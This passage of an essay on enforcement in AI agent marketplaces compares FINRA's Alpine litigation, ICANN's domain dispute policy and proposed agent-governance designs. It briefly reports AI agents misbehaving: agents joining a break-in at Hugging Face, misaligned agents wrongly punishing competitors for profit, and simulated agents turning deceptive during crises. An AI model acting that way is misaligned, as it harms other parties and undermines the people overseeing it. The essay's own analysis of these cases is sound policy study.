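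FINRA then changed its rules. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), an appeal to the SEC in an ordinary disciplinary case used to suspend lesser penalties such as fines but not an expulsion, even though expulsion was the penalty a firm was least likely to survive. An appeal now also suspends expulsions and cancellations of membership, but still not bars on individuals.

The rest of Alpine's case has gone badly. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell held that FINRA is a private body under the SEC's control, so the constitutional guarantee of due process does not bind it directly. She also rejected the argument that FINRA becomes part of the state because it both prosecutes and judges. The remaining claim, over the right to a jury trial, must go straight to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's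 lawyer said the firm would appeal the dismissal. FINRA's position is not entirely secure. The Justice Department opposed Alpine's earlier petition to the Supreme Court but did not defend FINRA's structure, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*.

*Alpine* does not affect an ordinary agent market, because an operator that enforces its own market's terms is not using government power. The small firm from the earlier example could not cite the case against the operator that suspended it.

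If Congress required every selling agent to belong to one approved enforcement system, software that expelled agents on its own would be in much the same position as FINRA's expedited proceeding. It would probably have to wait for a public authority before expelling an agent. A designer who wants official backing should therefore expect to give up instant, final removal.

Delaying a sanction until after review can also harm people, because violations can continue in the meantime. Alpine's alleged breaches were spread over about a year and averaged roughly $114 each, but an AI agent could make 35,000 charges in an afternoon. The appeals court distinguished expulsion from lesser sanctions, which leaves room for software to cap an agent's spending or hold its revenue in escrow during the review. It is less clear that an indefinite suspension would count as a lesser sanction, because it can close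 a small firm as surely as expulsion can.

FINRA's new rule does not protect a firm that never asked for a hearing. If notice went only to an agent, its owner could easily fail to ask for a hearing and lose protection, so the notice has to reach a person.

Critics also doubt how much the SEC's supervision of FINRA achieves. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it depends on a record that FINRA compiled. The criticism would be stronger against a reviewer who sees only the enforcement software's own log. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes another lawsuit, which alleges that FINRA's public complaint can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC has reviewed anything. In an agent market, other agents could react to a published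 accusation within seconds, so delaying an expulsion solves only part of the problem if the charge is published in the meantime.

### Internet addresses

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, has run a private system since 1999 for disputes over cybersquatting, which usually means registering an address that imitates somebody else's trademark. People who buy addresses accept the system in their contracts with registrars, the companies that sell them.

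Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), the trademark owner has to prove that the address is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the address, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith. One or three human panellists decide, normally within about two months. They can cancel the address or transfer it to the trademark owner, but they can't award damages or impose a fine.

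The registrar does not judge the dispute. After a decision against the holder, it waits ten business days before carrying it out. If the holder shows within that time that it has sued the trademark owner, the registrar leaves the address unchanged until the lawsuit is over. Either side can also go to court before the panel starts.

Courts do not have to defer to the panel's decision. In *Barcelona.com* (2003), a panel had ordered a company to transfer that domain name to Barcelona's city council. A US appeals court gave the decision no deference and ruled for the company. Panel decisions have much less legal force than arbitral awards, which is a large part of why such a quick procedure is tolerable.

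The system is also popular with trademark owners. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, is one of the bodies that administer cases. It handled more than 6,200 in 2025, its most in any year, and has resolved over 80,000 in 25 years.

Two smaller rules would be worth copying. The holder cannot transfer the address during a case or for fifteen business days afterwards, so it can't escape the decision by changing the name on the registration. If ICANN changes the policy during a case, the old version applies until the dispute ends. Designers of agent markets that never close also have to decide which version of their rules applies to a pending dispute.

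The trademark owner chooses which approved body hears the case and usually pays for it, which gives those bodies a commercial reason to please trademark owners. The procedure is also slow for emergencies. WIPO reports a 2025 case in which someone used a disputed address and nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account.

The model fits some agent misconduct much better than others. Cybersquatting is a narrow offence, the evidence is mostly documents, and a registrar can carry out the decision by changing one record. A dispute over a misleading listing is similar, especially if the only remedy is to take the listing down. Suspected collusion among 30 agents is different, because a panel would need market data and the remedy would affect traders who were not parties to the case.

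### What the two systems have in common

Five conditions recur.

| Condition | Brokers | Internet addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A known rule-maker | FINRA | ICANN |
| Public approval or audit | The SEC can change rules and review decisions | No regulator, but panels publish their decisions |
| Notice | The firm receives the charges and can ask for a hearing | The holder receives the complaint and has 20 days to answer |
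| Appeal | Within FINRA, then the SEC, then a court | A new lawsuit |
| Power to withdraw authority | The SEC can revoke FINRA's registration | ICANN can remove a dispute body from its approved list |

The second and fourth conditions partly substitute for each other. FINRA can impose heavy penalties and its members have no alternative to it, so a public agency supervises it closely. ICANN has no comparable supervisor, but its panels can order only two remedies and the losing side can start again in court.

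An agent market can follow either pattern. A market that keeps its penalties small and reversible and lets parties go to court can probably manage without a regulator. One that confiscates large stakes or excludes agents from a whole industry should expect public supervision. The market that suspended the small firm followed neither pattern, and it gave no notice.

Both systems also delay their harshest penalty until the losing side has had a chance to take the case to an outsider. Most designs for AI agents lack this delay.

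### Four designs for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design focused on who is responsible for an agent. Widely used technical standards can already confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. In this design, an independent registry links every agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent carries machine-readable legal documents, and software checks each act against these documents and the law in force at that moment. Revoking an agent's authority works as a "legal kill switch".

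This helps with the first and last conditions, and it would keep an agent's rules up to date when the law changes. But it assumes that software can tell whether an act is lawful. Software can easily check a $100 spending limit, but deciding whether a battery listing is misleading takes judgement, so it would need something like the AI judge and would make the same errors. The architecture also depends on legislators, and on other companies admitting only registered agents. Its designers list empirical validation, a model of possible attacks and the governance of the registry among their open questions.

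*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a framework whose strong point is audit. ETHOS would list agents in a global registry and sort them into four risk tiers by autonomy, decision complexity, adaptability and potential impact. Minimal-risk agents would certify themselves. Moderate-risk agents would have to disclose that they are AI and pass privacy and bias checks. High-risk agents would face audits and continuous monitoring, and agents in the top tier would be banned. Agents could operate through special legal entities with limited liability and compulsory insurance.

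ETHOS sensibly treats judicial AI as high-risk and customer-service agents as moderate-risk, so an AI judge would face closer scrutiny than many of the sellers it polices. But ETHOS also bans its top tier, which includes warfare agents and mass surveillance. Governments are the main users of both, and a registry governed by token holders cannot ban a government's agents. The framework, which is presented as conceptual, assumes an authority strong enough to impose its penalties.

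Ruan's main concern in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* is that one agent often plans a task, carries it out and then evaluates its own work. To prevent this, he proposes separate branches for making rules, doing the work and judging it. The work happens inside protected hardware, and the judging branch checks the result before anything irreversible happens. Difficult cases go to a DAO that acts as a court. When the system detects a violation, it penalises the agent and changes the shared rules to protect every other agent from the same failure.

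This would give the small firm a judge that did not write the rules. Existing law requires less. FINRA writes rules, prosecutes and judges, and the courts have so far accepted this because the SEC can overrule it. Separate branches add little if the same token holders control all of them. If the rules change after each incident, a false positive would spread a bad rule to the whole network. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, which is evidence of the problem but not of whether his remedy works. He illustrates the remedy with a worked example of a cross-border payment, and concedes that it needs more theory to explain why everyone should accept the DAO's decisions.

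Distributed Legal Infrastructure, which Chaffer and colleagues proposed in March 2026, is the broadest of the four. Its five layers are identity, machine-readable constraints, adjudication, market regulation and portability. The identity layer uses soulbound credentials. Before anyone deploys an agent, the constraints layer checks its planned conduct against the rules. The adjudication layer draws on token juries, and the market layer adds disclosure, labels, audits, competition policy and insurance.

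Portability is the most original layer. An agent's identity, permissions, evidence and verdicts would follow it from one platform to another, even across borders. This would stop a dishonest seller from starting over in another market, but it would also spread mistakes. If one market wrongly suspended the small firm, every other market could enforce the suspension within minutes. Markets should therefore be free to refuse each other's verdicts, as courts can refuse to enforce foreign arbitral awards. A successful appeal should also reach other markets as fast as the original suspension did.

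The design handles identity well and provides for appeals. It mostly assumes the public approval, because it leaves open which authority makes the final decision when two platforms or countries disagree. It is a reference framework, and nobody has tested the five layers together.

### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. AI companies would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would audit the regulators and could revoke their licences.

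The core of this proposal is public approval and withdrawal of authority, and it assumes that the government can measure the outcome. For peer enforcement, the government could require that no more than one suspension in twenty be wrongful. Human reviewers could re-examine 200 randomly chosen suspensions and estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points if it was near that limit. Estimating how many violators the system misses would take more work, because the reviewers would also have to investigate agents that nobody had accused.

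Competition between regulators could produce better methods, or it could reward the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The licensing authority therefore has to check results itself and be willing to close a regulator even if many of its customers are satisfied.

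A California bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year, so the idea has no track record for AI. However, England and Wales has long regulated lawyers through several approved bodies under a public board.

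### Law as shared punishment

Hadfield also makes a more fundamental argument that supports peer enforcement more strongly. In 2012, she and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed a model in which legal order depends on ordinary people's willingness to punish. The Knight First Amendment Institute published an essay that applies the model to AI agents.

Even a powerful state depends on cooperation. If police officers won't arrest, judges won't rule and presidents ignore court orders, the written law has no effect. For most of history, people had no police and enforced rules by criticising offenders, refusing to trade with them or expelling them from the group. Merchants still refuse to trade with firms known for breaking contracts.

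Punishing someone is a burden, so people need a reason to do it, and they need to punish the same conduct. Suppose a seller gains 100 by cheating and loses 2 for every trader that then refuses to deal with it. If the other 99 traders each use their own definition of cheating and only 30 refuse, the seller loses 60 and still profits. If all 99 follow a source that has publicly classified the conduct as wrong, they all refuse and the seller loses 198, which is more than it gained.

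Hadfield and Weingast call this source a classification institution. A small band of hunter-gatherers can settle what counts as wrong through group discussion. Larger groups disagree more and meet more new situations, so they need an identifiable body to settle it. People will coordinate on that body's answers only if it is clear, stable, neutral and general, and gives impersonal reasons. These qualities are close to those legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. Such a body can also change the rules without upsetting the whole order, as legislators did when they made seat belts compulsory.

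The model assumes only that individuals pursue their own interests, so in principle it applies to software. The essay proposes building agents with "normative competence", the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this. The agents had norms of their own, but they learned what was acceptable mainly from each other. An agent very good at noticing its peers' approval would have joined the attack sooner. Normative competence is useful only if agents follow the right classification of what is acceptable, and at Hugging Face that classification should have come from outside the group.

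Other parts of the model apply less well to agents. The model is meant to explain why anyone would take on the burden of punishing a wrongdoer, but in Ye and Steinhardt's markets, removing a competitor was profitable, so misaligned agents punished too much. A public classification helps with this only if someone also checks whether the accusation is true.

Human punishers can also refuse. If a court's orders become outrageous, officials may stop carrying them out, and this possibility limits what the court can do. A Controller program that automatically applies every valid sanction removes that limit. So do 100 agents that run on one model, because they are likely to refuse together or not at all. This is a good reason to keep some people in the enforcement process who are free to refuse, even if the software is usually right.

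### Whether this puts control back in the centre

Many supporters of decentralised systems would object that the five conditions defeat the purpose of decentralisation. A known rule-maker, a registry and a power to withdraw authority all give somebody control, and whoever holds it can favour friends, give in to a government or have their passwords stolen. Tomašev and colleagues worry about who would capture the central infrastructure in their own design, and a global registry of agents would be a more attractive target.

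The objection is right about systems designed to be unstoppable. They cannot meet the last condition, and a court order to restore a stake will have no effect on them. Such a system can still operate, but nobody should expect the law to give it any authority.

Most of the proposals have other aims, though. Some use many observers because one overseer misses too much, and others are meant to stop a single company from judging disputes in which it has an interest. Both aims are compatible with having a rule-maker. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, everybody relies on a shared classification of conduct and takes part in punishment. Disputes over internet addresses are handled similarly. Thousands of trademark owners look for violations, several bodies supply panels, many registrars carry out the panels' decisions, and courts in different countries can overrule those decisions.

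The objection is strongest against the registry. If every market consulted one register of agents, removal from it would exclude a seller from all of them, so a mistaken removal would do more harm than a mistake by any single market. Several competing registrars would reduce that danger but would let dishonest owners look for the laxest one. ICANN's compromise is to have many registrars apply a single policy, which concentrates power in whoever can amend it. The policy's only remedy for an address holder who objects to an amendment is to give up the address without a refund.
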